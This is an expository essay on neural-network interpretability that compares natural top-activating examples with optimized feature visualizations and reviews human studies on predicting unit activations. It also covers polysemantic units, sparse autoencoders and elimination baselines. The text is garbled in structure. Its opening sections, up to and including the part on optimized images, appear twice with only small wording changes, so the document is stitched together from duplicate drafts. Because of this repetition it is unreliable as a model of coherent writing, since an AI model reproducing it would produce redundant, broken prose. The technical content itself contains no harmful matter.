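# Natural examples and synthetic inputs as evidence about what neural network features represent

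## Two ways to learn what a unit responds to

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A unit is a measurable element inside a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a particular input. In image networks, the unit of interest is often a channel, which applies the same weights at every position in the image, producing a grid of numbers. Averaging the grid gives one activation per image.

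Interpretability researchers try to work out what these internal numbers stand for. If a unit's activation rises whenever a dog's snout is in view and stays low otherwise, a researcher can describe the unit as a snout detector and begin to explain how the network gets from pixels to the answer "dog". The approach comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) begins with that experiment and surveys the equivalent methods for artificial networks.

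A researcher can search a large collection of real inputs for the ones that most activate a unit in an artificial network (natural examples), or can make inputs to test the unit (synthetic inputs). The two methods often suggest different answers about what the same unit responds to.

### Units, features and mixed meanings

Some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One example is in InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Unit 55 in one of its later layers, mixed4e, activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Zoom In* that no subtle property common to cats and cars explains this, because images made to activate the unit contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things. Polysemantic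 units make a network much harder to analyse, since a connection between two units with five meanings each could be carrying any of 25 relationships.

Language models also have units that respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its data than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. But mixed units can lower a model's loss even without superposition. The paper gives the example of a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron switches on for only one context, the model predicts that word perfectly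 and splits its probability evenly among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for two contexts, the model always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that responds to two contexts, even though it is harder to interpret.

If individual neurons are the wrong thing to look at, researchers can look for better directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the internal activity of the first from a few active elements at a time. It approximates each vector of activity x as

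x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction in the space of neuron activations, and fᵢ(x) says how strongly that direction is present. The training objective penalizes errors in the reconstruction and also penalizes the total size of the fᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero for any given input. Each direction is an SAE feature, and fᵢ(x) is its activation. Bricken and colleagues broke down a layer of 512 neurons in this way into as many as 131,072 features, though they concentrated on a set of 4,096.

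Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to InceptionV1, the original image network. One of its neurons responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split this neuron mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty. The third feature's maximum activation then fell, while those of the single-orientation features rose.

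An SAE supplies directions without saying what they mean. Somebody still has to find out what each feature responds to, and the tools for that are the same ones that researchers use on neurons. (Another option is to keep the neuron and split the explanation. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, sort a language-model neuron's activations into distinct clusters of meaning before describing it.)

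### Collecting natural examples

To find natural examples, a researcher runs every image in a dataset through the network, records the unit's activation for each, and displays the few images with the highest activations. The dataset is often the network's own training images or a held-out set from the same source. Nguyen and colleagues give nine as the common number of images to display. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses 20 per feature, with a heat map over each image to show where the feature was active.

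The images that activate a unit most can give a narrow view of what it responds to, so some researchers also look at images from lower in the ranking. Gorton divided the range between zero and a feature's highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and drew random images from each, to show moderate activations as well as extreme ones. Others add images that barely activate the unit. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by asking a language model to predict which of two unseen photographs would activate a given SAE feature more. For one set of features on a dataset of North American birds, the model was right 66.3% of the time when it saw only the top images and 73.0% when it also saw the bottom ones (guessing would give 50%).

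The choice of threshold also matters. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that when strong activations are rare, most of the images above a given threshold tend to be only just above it. A small change in the threshold can then change many of the examples, and therefore what the feature appears to represent.

### Making an optimized image

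An optimized image, or feature visualization, starts as random noise. The researcher holds the network's weights fixed, computes the unit's activation for the noise, and then computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the activation would change if that pixel changed slightly. Shifting all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation produces a new image:

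xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, a is the unit's activation and ε is the size of the step. The researcher repeats this step many times. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the article that popularized the method, used 2,560 steps per image. The general name for the procedure is activation maximization. Training a network uses the same calculus but changes the weights instead of the images.

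In this basic form, the method works badly. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly activates the "bell pepper" output of a classifier, and that the classifier labels as a bell pepper, but that looks like coloured static to a person. Noise of this kind seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Part of the cause appears to be the way many image networks shrink their grids from layer to layer, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient. People can learn little about what a unit is for from an image they can't interpret.

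Researchers therefore subtract a penalty:

x* = argmax [activation(x) − λR(x)]

The optimized image x* maximizes the unit's activation minus λ times R(x), where R(x) is large for images that look unnatural and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle. Another is the sum of squared pixel values, which discourages extreme intensities. *SALVE* (2025) uses both penalties for SAE features, and also randomly transforms the image before each step so that the result cannot depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. The 2017 article used small random transformations, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to five degrees, and changes of scale of up to 5%.

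Nothing in the network determines R or λ. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, acknowledge that a function matching the structure of natural images is hard to find, so researchers have to use proxies. Each proxy affects the resulting image. Penalizing total variation suppresses noise but also edges, which may be exactly what the unit detects. The study of patients' neurons mentioned above penalized bright pixels to promote dark backgrounds, so a dark background in one of its optimized images is weak evidence about the feature.

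A stronger remedy is to generate the pictures with another network. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture, and the researcher optimizes the code instead of the pixels. The pictures are far more lifelike, but it is unclear which parts of them reflect the unit and which reflect what the generator tends to produce.

Researchers also have to choose what quantity to maximize. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimized for the output "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, since the two antelopes look alike. To see what is unique to one unit, researchers have to build that requirement into the objective.

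Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert arrange all of these options on a single scale, which I find the most useful way to think about them.

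## Two ways to learn what a unit responds to

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A unit is a measurable element of a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a particular input. In image networks, the unit studied is often a channel, which applies the same weights at every position in the image and so produces a grid of numbers. Averaging the grid gives one activation per image.

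Interpretability research tries to determine what these internal numbers stand for. If a unit's activation rises whenever a dog's snout is in view and stays low otherwise, a researcher can describe the unit as a snout detector and begin to explain how the network gets from pixels to the answer "dog". The approach has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) begins with that experiment and surveys the equivalent methods for artificial networks.

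To learn what a unit in an artificial network responds to, a researcher can search a large collection of real inputs for the ones that activate it most (natural examples) or make inputs to test it (synthetic inputs). The two methods often suggest different answers for the same unit.

### Units, features and mixed meanings

Some units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Unit 55 in mixed4e, one of its later layers, activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) rules out a subtle property common to cats and cars, because images made to activate the unit contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things. Polysemantic units make a network much harder to analyse,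 since a connection between two units with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider one by one.

Language models also have neurons that respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One likely explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its data than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons.

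But mixed units can lower a model's loss even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own distinct word. If the neuron switches on for only one context, the model predicts that context's word perfectly and splits its probability equally among three words in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for two contexts, the model always splits its probability equally between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

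If individual neurons are the wrong thing to look at, researchers can look for better directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild the internal activity of the first from a few active elements at a time. It approximates each vector of activity x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction in the space of neuron activations, and fᵢ(x) measures how strongly that direction is present. The training objective penalizes errors in the reconstruction and also the total size of the fᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero for any given input. Each direction is an SAE feature, and fᵢ(x) is its activation. Bricken and colleagues broke down a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features, though they concentrated on a set of 4,096.

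In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the image network. One neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty. The maximum activation of the feature that responded to both orientations fell, while those of the single-orientation features rose.

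An SAE supplies directions without any account of what they mean. Somebody still has to find out what each feature responds to, and the tools for that are the same ones that researchers use on neurons. (Another option is to keep the neuron and split the explanation. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, sort a language-model neuron's activations into distinct clusters of meaning and refine a description of each.)

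### Collecting natural examples

To collect natural examples, a researcher runs every image in a dataset through the network, ranks the images by the unit's activation, and displays the top few. The dataset is often the network's own training images or a held-out set from the same source. Nguyen and colleagues say researchers commonly display nine images. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) displays 20 per feature, with heat maps showing where the feature was active.

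The top-ranked images can give a narrow view of a unit, so some researchers also include images from lower in the ranking. Gorton divided the range between zero and a feature's highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and drew random images from each. Others add images that barely activate the unit. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured how much this helps by asking a language model to predict which of two unseen photographs would activate a given SAE feature more. For one set of features on a dataset of bird photographs, the model was right 66.3% of the time when it saw only the top images and 73.0% when it also saw the bottom ones (guessing would give 50%).

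Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that when strong activations are rare, most of the images above a given activation threshold tend to barely exceed it. Moving the threshold slightly can then replace many of the examples and change what the feature appears to represent.

### Making an optimized image

An optimized image, or feature visualization, starts as random noise. The researcher holds the network's weights fixed, computes the unit's activation for the noise, and then computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the activation would change if that pixel changed slightly. Shifting all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation produces a new image:

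xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, a is the unit's activation and ε is the step size. The general name for this procedure is activation maximization. Training a network uses the same calculus but changes the weights instead of the images. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which established the method as a standard tool, usually used 2,560 steps per image.

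In this bare form, the method works badly. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly activates a classifier's "bell pepper" output and that the classifier labels as a bell pepper, but that nobody would recognize as one. The patterns in such images seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with slight changes that make a network give an entirely different answer. Part of the cause appears to be the way image networks shrink their grids from layer to layer, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient. People can learn little about what a unit is for from an image they cannot interpret.

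Researchers therefore subtract a penalty:

x* = argmax [activation(x) − λR(x)]

The optimized image x* maximizes the unit's activation minus λR(x), where R(x) is large for images that look unnatural and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle. Another is the sum of squared pixel values, which discourages extreme intensities. *SALVE* (2025) applies both to SAE features and randomly transforms the image at each step, so that the result does not depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. *Feature Visualization* used small random transformations: a shift of up to 16 pixels, scaling of up to 5%, a rotation of up to five degrees, and a second, smaller shift.

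The network does not determine R or λ. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, acknowledge that a function matching the structure of natural images is hard to find, so researchers have to use proxies. Each proxy affects the resulting image. Penalizing total variation suppresses noise, but it also suppresses edges, which may be what the unit detects. *Resolving superposition in AI* includes a penalty on pixel values whose stated purpose is to promote dark backgrounds, so a dark background in one of its optimized images is weak evidence about the feature.

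A stronger remedy is to use another network to generate the picture. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture, and the researcher optimizes the code instead of the pixels. The pictures are far more lifelike, but it is unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generator.

Researchers also have to choose which quantity to maximize. An image optimized for the output "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike. A researcher who wants to see what is unique to one unit has to include that requirement in the objective.

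Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert order these options by how strictly they constrain the image, from optimization without any penalty to dataset search, which allows only existing photographs. Stronger constraints make the images more realistic but risk bringing back misleading correlations.

### Generated and edited inputs

Optimization is only one way to make a synthetic input. A generated input is text or an image that another model produces to fit, or to challenge, a description of a feature. If the description is "Korean text", a language model can write new Korean sentences and near misses in Japanese, and the researcher can check whether the feature activates only on the Korean. For images, a text prompt can steer an image generator. Zhou and colleagues object that the image will then lack anything the unit responds to that the prompt fails to describe. Researchers sometimes draw or render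 the stimuli themselves. Olah and colleagues, for example, tested curve detectors on artificial curves of varying orientation and curvature.

An edited input is a real input with one thing changed. A well-chosen edit can settle a question that many unedited photographs leave open. For example, Nguyen and colleagues optimized images to make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got images of branches and trees with no birds. They then took a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network captioned correctly, and removed the bird with Photoshop. The network's caption still mentioned a bird. The optimized images had suggested that branches alone were enough to produce such a caption, and the edit confirmed this on a photograph.

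### Causes and correlates

The original argument for synthetic inputs is that things often appear together in photographs. A unit that activates for a picture of a bird on a branch might be responding to the bird or to the branch, and more pictures of birds on branches will not show which. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". The paper pairs real and optimized images for four units, with captions that give two possible descriptions of each unit: baseball or stripes, animal faces or snouts, clouds or fluffiness, and buildings or sky.

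The argument for optimized images is that they begin as noise, so anything that appears in them is there because it raised the activation. A photograph of a baseball may contain grass and a glove even if they have no effect on the unit, while an optimized image should contain them only if they do. This is a good argument for images made without penalties. It is weaker for the images people actually look at, because the penalty or the generator also affects what appears in them. Four units can illustrate the problem, but they are too few to show how often the top photographs are misleading.

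The ambiguity seen in the neurons studied in 2017 also affects SAE features. Gu and colleagues report that researchers still commonly interpret the SAE features of vision models from their top-activating images. They show two features that activate on nearly identical images, in the same regions, even though one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density.

Nguyen and colleagues add that the informative image may be missing from the dataset, since any collection covers very little of the space of possible images. They give the example of a software bug that silently swaps the colour channels of every image before it reaches the network. Optimized images for a network trained this way come out in the swapped colours and so reveal the bug, while the top photographs would look normal when viewed in their original files.

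### The case for real examples

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) argue that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural inputs, because those are the inputs a deployed network receives. If so, it may not be an advantage that synthetic images are free from the constraints of real photographs. In their experiments, people predicted activations better from natural examples. The researchers also worry that the penalties make optimized images attractive without making them accurate, and that an image optimized for maximum activation may hide features that produce, say, 70% of that maximum.

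Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concede that a dataset contains varied examples across the whole range of activation, while optimization generally yields one extremely positive image. Unit 143 in layer mixed4a shows how a single optimized image can mislead. Simple optimization produced an image with eyes and downward curves that looked like the top of a dog's head. When they optimized several images at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one curved upward, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. They checked this guess against real photographs, including one of a spoon similar in colour and texture to dog fur, and found it broadly correct.

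Olah and colleagues recommend combining real and synthetic inputs because the two provided different evidence there. The optimized image establishes a causal link, and the dataset examples test how the unit behaves in practice and whether it also reacts to something else. But using both does not resolve conflicts between them. If the top photographs for a unit all show baseballs and its optimized image shows stripes, the labels "baseball" and "stripes" give opposite predictions about whether the unit will respond to a striped shirt. A researcher then has to decide whether to trust the photographs, which are real but may share an irrelevant property, or the optimized image, which isolates a cause but may never resemble anything the network will see.

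## Can people predict activations from examples and from synthetic images?

If a set of images shows a person what a unit responds to, that person should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new image. Borowski and colleagues tested people on such predictions and found that natural examples helped them more than synthetic images did. A larger study later found the same advantage in other networks. However, people can do fairly well at the task without understanding the unit, so a good score does not necessarily show that the images explained it.

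### One trial of the experiment

In each trial, a participant looks at images for one unit of InceptionV1. One side of the screen shows nine reference images that strongly activate the unit, and the other shows nine that activate it least. The researchers recorded activations before the network sets negative values to zero, so the least-activating images have strongly negative activations. Between the two sets are two photographs, the query images. One strongly activates the unit, and the other is among the images that activate it least. The participant clicks a number from 1 to 3 to choose the one they think activates the unit more and to record their confidence. The screen then shows the correct answer. There is no time limit, and someone who guesses will be right half the time.

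The query images are always photographs, but the reference images are either photographs or optimized images. With optimized references, one side of the screen shows images made to raise the unit's activation as far as possible, and the other shows images made to lower it as far as possible. The optimization followed the method and settings of *Feature Visualization*. The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images. Different participants saw different photographs for the same unit, so the results do not depend on a few particular images.

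Participants can do this task without knowing how neural networks work. The experimenter told those without that background that the strongly activating images were a computer program's "favorite images" and asked which of the two photographs would be another favorite.

Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the most a person could learn from reference images, so they made the task as easy as they could, in particular by taking the two query images from opposite extremes of the unit's activations. Their results are therefore closer to an upper limit on people's understanding than to a typical level.

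### Photographs against optimized images

The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with image networks, and covered 45 units from nine layers. Participants chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs as references, in 82% with optimized images, and at close to the chance rate with no references. Optimized images therefore carry information about a unit, but people made more than twice as many errors with them as with photographs. They were also less confident with optimized images and took about 3.7 seconds longer to answer correctly. Photographs worked better in most layers, including the early ones that respond to simple patterns and colours.

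A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 units, varied the number of reference images. With nine strongly activating and nine least-activating images, as before, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for optimized images. When Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image and no least-activating ones, as many publications do, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 64% for optimized images. The other two layouts showed nine strongly activating images alone, or one strongly activating and one least-activating image. People were more accurate with photographs in all four layouts, and additional photographs helped them more than additional optimized images did.

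Participants did better with photographs as references than with synthetic images in both experiments, by 10 points in the first and 19 in the second. The layout was the same, but the experiments were small and had different participants and only some units in common, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Ten participants in the second experiment were experts and 13 were not. The researchers expected the experts to do better but found no significant difference, though with so few people they could easily have missed a small one. The result suggested that researchers could recruit ordinary members of the public, which made later studies much easier to run.

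Published optimized images may mostly show units that researchers picked because the images look clear. If so, researchers might underrate the method by testing it on random units and overrate it by testing it on published ones. In the first experiment, 9 of the 45 units were hand-picked for interpretability, mostly from those that *Feature Visualization* highlights, and the other 36 were random. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units. The difference was not significant for either kind of reference alone, but it was when the two were pooled (p = 0.035). Photographs helped more than optimized images even for the hand-picked units, so an unlucky choice of units does not explain the result.

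Results differed greatly between some units. For one unit in layer mixed4d, only four of the ten participants were right when they saw optimized images, while nine were right when they saw photographs. For one in mixed5b, four were right with photographs and nine with optimized images. Ten answers per unit are too few to rely on, but cases like the mixed5b unit are a reason not to discard optimized images altogether. The researchers had the impression that references were least helpful when they were very varied, or when their common features did not match any familiar concept.

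Participants also disagreed about whether optimized images made sense. Before the main trials, they rated how well these images explained the photographs that activate the same unit, on a scale from −100 to 100. The ratings varied widely and averaged near zero. In interviews, a few people said they found the optimized images exhausting to interpret, and four said their first gut feeling about them was more reliable.

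### More networks and harder queries

These experiments all used one network from 2014, and researchers had developed their methods for making optimized images largely on that network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applied the task to 767 units across nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

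Photographs were again more helpful than optimized images in all seven networks for which the researchers tested both. The other two networks were vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a grid of patches. The researchers knew of no generally accepted way to make optimized images for them.

Settings tuned for InceptionV1 could have produced poor optimized images for other networks, so Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the optimization separately for each unit. They made the images as varied as they could while ensuring that each one activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. They also tested a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, because earlier work suggested that such networks yield cleaner optimized images. People did significantly better with optimized images from this version than with those from the ordinary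 ResNet-50, but photographs still helped far more.

In almost every network, people using photographs were right more often when they felt sure. With optimized images, this held for two networks at most, so a researcher's certainty about what an optimized image shows is probably weak evidence that the researcher is right.

With photographs, accuracy was around 80% for every network, and neither larger networks nor larger training sets improved it. To test how far people's understanding went, the researchers repeated the experiment with less extreme query images for ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images.

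In the easy version, the references and the strongly activating query all come from roughly the top 200 of about 1.28 million training images. The harder versions leave the references unchanged but take this query from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile. Even at the 99th percentile, nearly 13,000 images activate the unit more strongly than the query does. The other query image moves in from the bottom of the ranking in the same way.

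Accuracy with photographs fell sharply when the queries first became less extreme, and kept falling as they became less extreme still. With optimized images, accuracy fell close to chance after only a small step. The units people did well on in the easy version were not reliably easy in the harder versions.

A researcher who labels a unit "dog snouts" usually means to describe what it does whenever it is active. An image at the 99th percentile still produces one of the unit's stronger activations. If people struggle to tell it apart from an image near the bottom of the ranking, they have learned from the reference images about a few hundred extreme cases and much less about the unit's ordinary behaviour.

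The harder version may not be a fair test, because a unit could respond to one thing at its highest activations and to something else at more moderate ones. The references would then be no use for judging the queries. Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the activations of 15 random InceptionV1 units and found that each distribution had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. They took this as a sign that the easy and hard queries involve the same kind of behaviour. This is weak evidence, because a unit that responds to both cats and cars would also have a smooth distribution if its activations for the two overlapped. The fall in accuracy could therefore mean that people misread the references, or that the references show only part of what the unit responds to. Either explanation is a reason not to rely on a handful of extreme images.

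### Matching photographs to photographs

Since the query images were photographs, photographic references may have had an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that people want explanations of natural inputs. If optimized images showed more precisely what a unit is sensitive to, as supporters of the method expect, that precision should have improved people's predictions.

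The reply is a good answer to anyone who expects optimized images to help with ordinary photographs. But it does not establish that people who saw photographs had learned what the unit responds to. If the top photographs for a stripe detector all show baseballs, the strongly activating query will probably show one as well, since it comes from the same part of the ranking. A participant who thinks that the unit detects baseballs will choose correctly, and so will one who thinks that it detects stripes. The task rewards both equally, so it cannot separate causes from correlates. (Occlusion experiments, which hide part of a photograph, get closer to testing causes.)

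The optimized images in the first experiment also activated their units about ten times as strongly as the top photographs did, and far more strongly than any query image. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimization when the images activated the units as strongly as the photographs did. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful, so they did not make the comparison fairer.

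There is some evidence that visual resemblance is enough to do well at the task. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. The program uses DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. For a query image q, let s⁺(q) be its average similarity to the strongly activating references and s⁻(q) its average similarity to the least-activating ones. The difference

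d(q) = s⁺(q) − s⁻(q)

measures how much more the query looks like the first group than the second. If q⁺ is the query that strongly activates the unit and q⁻ is the other one, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ(α[d(q⁺) − d(q⁻)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and α controls how quickly p moves away from one half. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials. The researchers fitted only α to human data, using 5% of the units that people had already judged.

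The score tracks human accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units. Because the human figures rest on about 30 answers per unit, the researchers estimate that noise would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82 across units. They also used the score to predict accuracy on untested units before collecting human answers. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then recruited 236 people to judge them. The correlation on these units was 0.85.

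Zimmermann and colleagues applied the program to more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The program only compares how images look, without using any hypothesis about what a unit detects, and this is enough to predict which units people will find easy. People may often be doing something similar, which raises a question about what the task measures.

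Changes in the score during training support the same conclusion. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through its dataset. Before any training, the average score was already above chance, and the top images suggested that the units depended heavily on colour. The score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass, then declined as the network became better at classifying images. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple features such as colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. A high score may therefore show that a unit's images are easy to match by eye, and matching is easiest for the simplest features.

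### Right answers by elimination

A participant can also choose correctly by working out what a unit does not respond to, and some participants in the early experiments said they did this. They identified the least-activating query and chose the other one. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the least-activating references make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector, while the strongly activating ones have nothing in common that is easy to name. A participant can reject a photograph of corn and answer correctly without any idea of what the unit detects.

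Colin and colleagues tested how often people can choose correctly by elimination alone, using two networks from the 2023 study, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called ViT-B/32. They kept the least-activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000. These replacements carry little or no information about the unit, so anyone relying on them would have to guess. People chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 (62 participants, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (46 participants, 1,840 trials), both significantly above the 50% expected from guessing.

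*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) gives separate evidence that 50% is the wrong baseline. Participants saw 24 images from one end of a unit's ranking, then chose which of two further groups of 24, one from each end, matched them. They were right 96% of the time for a network trained on a million labelled images and 68% of the time for an untrained network. The untrained network had built-in edge filters but no learned features, so the 68% can't measure how well people understand them. Images that produce similar activations tend to look alike in some way, even when the network has learned nothing, and this raises scores separately from elimination.

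These findings weaken absolute scores the most as evidence of understanding. When people score 80% on a task where guessing would give 50%, some of the 30 extra points come from elimination, and others may come from resemblances that have little to do with anything a network has learned. The share of points from these sources also varies between networks.

That variation undermines rankings of networks too. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's own baseline, which puts ResNet-50 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 27 points above, and so reverses the order. But subtraction is only one way to make the correction. Suppose instead that people understand the references in a fraction k of trials and always answer those correctly, and that in the rest they do as well as the people in the control experiment, whose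 accuracy was b. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)b, so k = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b)

which gives about 0.58 for ResNet-50 and 0.57 for ViT-B/32, practically a tie. The data do not favour either network. This fits with the 2023 study's own conclusion that the differences between networks were too small to matter in practice.

The automated score has the same problem, because its formula also uses the least-activating references. If the strongly activating references carried no information, s⁺ would be about the same for both queries, and the expression in square brackets would reduce to s⁻(q⁻) − s⁻(q⁺). This is positive whenever the least-activating query looks more like the least-activating references than the other query does, so the program would also choose correctly by elimination. The average score varied only from about 0.80 to 0.91 across the 835 networks, so baselines that differ by more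 than six points between two networks could change many positions in the ranking.

Accuracy may also have fallen with harder queries partly because elimination became more difficult. In those trials, the weaker query was no longer one of the unit's least-activating images, so it would have been harder to rule out. The fall could therefore reflect more than the limits of what people learn from the top images.

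The advantage of natural examples over optimized images is more secure. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, half of the layouts had no least-activating references, and participants shown those layouts still did better with photographs. When they saw a single image, they scored 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthetic image. Resemblance between photographs could account for some of this difference, but the kind of elimination that Colin and colleagues measured could not, because participants had no examples of what the unit does not respond to. Elimination could have exaggerated the advantage in trials that included both kinds of references, since a photograph that a unit does not respond to is probably easier to recognize from other photographs than from synthetic images.

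Elimination is harder to rule out in the evidence from other networks. The 2023 study always showed references on both sides, and the control experiment used only photographs, so it gives no baseline for optimized images. The advantage of photographs in those networks was large and consistent, and elimination is unlikely to explain all of it. However, the comparison that avoids this problem covers only InceptionV1 and 23 people.

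### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues propose two tasks that people cannot solve by elimination. They tested about 6,000 SAE features from six vision transformers, choosing features over individual units to reduce the problem of mixed meanings. They analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 people.

In the first task, a participant studies a feature and then clicks on the part of a new photograph where they expect it to be active. A heatmap of the feature's activity in that photograph determines the score. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels with a value no higher than the one at the click, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

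s = 0.5 · p/m if p is below m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

so that a click on a spot of average activity earns 0.5 and a click on the most active spot earns 1. This puts features that are active in one small area on the same scale as features that are active across much of the image.

In the second task, participants describe the feature in their own words and rate their confidence. The researchers use a separate model to measure how well each description fits the image regions where the feature is most active, and they measure how similar participants' descriptions of the same feature are. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure tests the descriptions against the network itself. A description could therefore fit the images and be common among participants but still be wrong about what makes the feature activate.

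An ordinary supervised network had the highest click score, 86 out of 100. Four newer general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80. People were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, one of the newer models, although it had the lowest click score and the least agreement between descriptions. This is another reason to discount people's confidence, including the greater confidence people had with photographs in the earlier experiments.

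The click task depends on the heatmaps, which were both part of the explanation and the standard for scoring. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, every model's score fell by 6 to 14 points, though the broad order of the models stayed the same.

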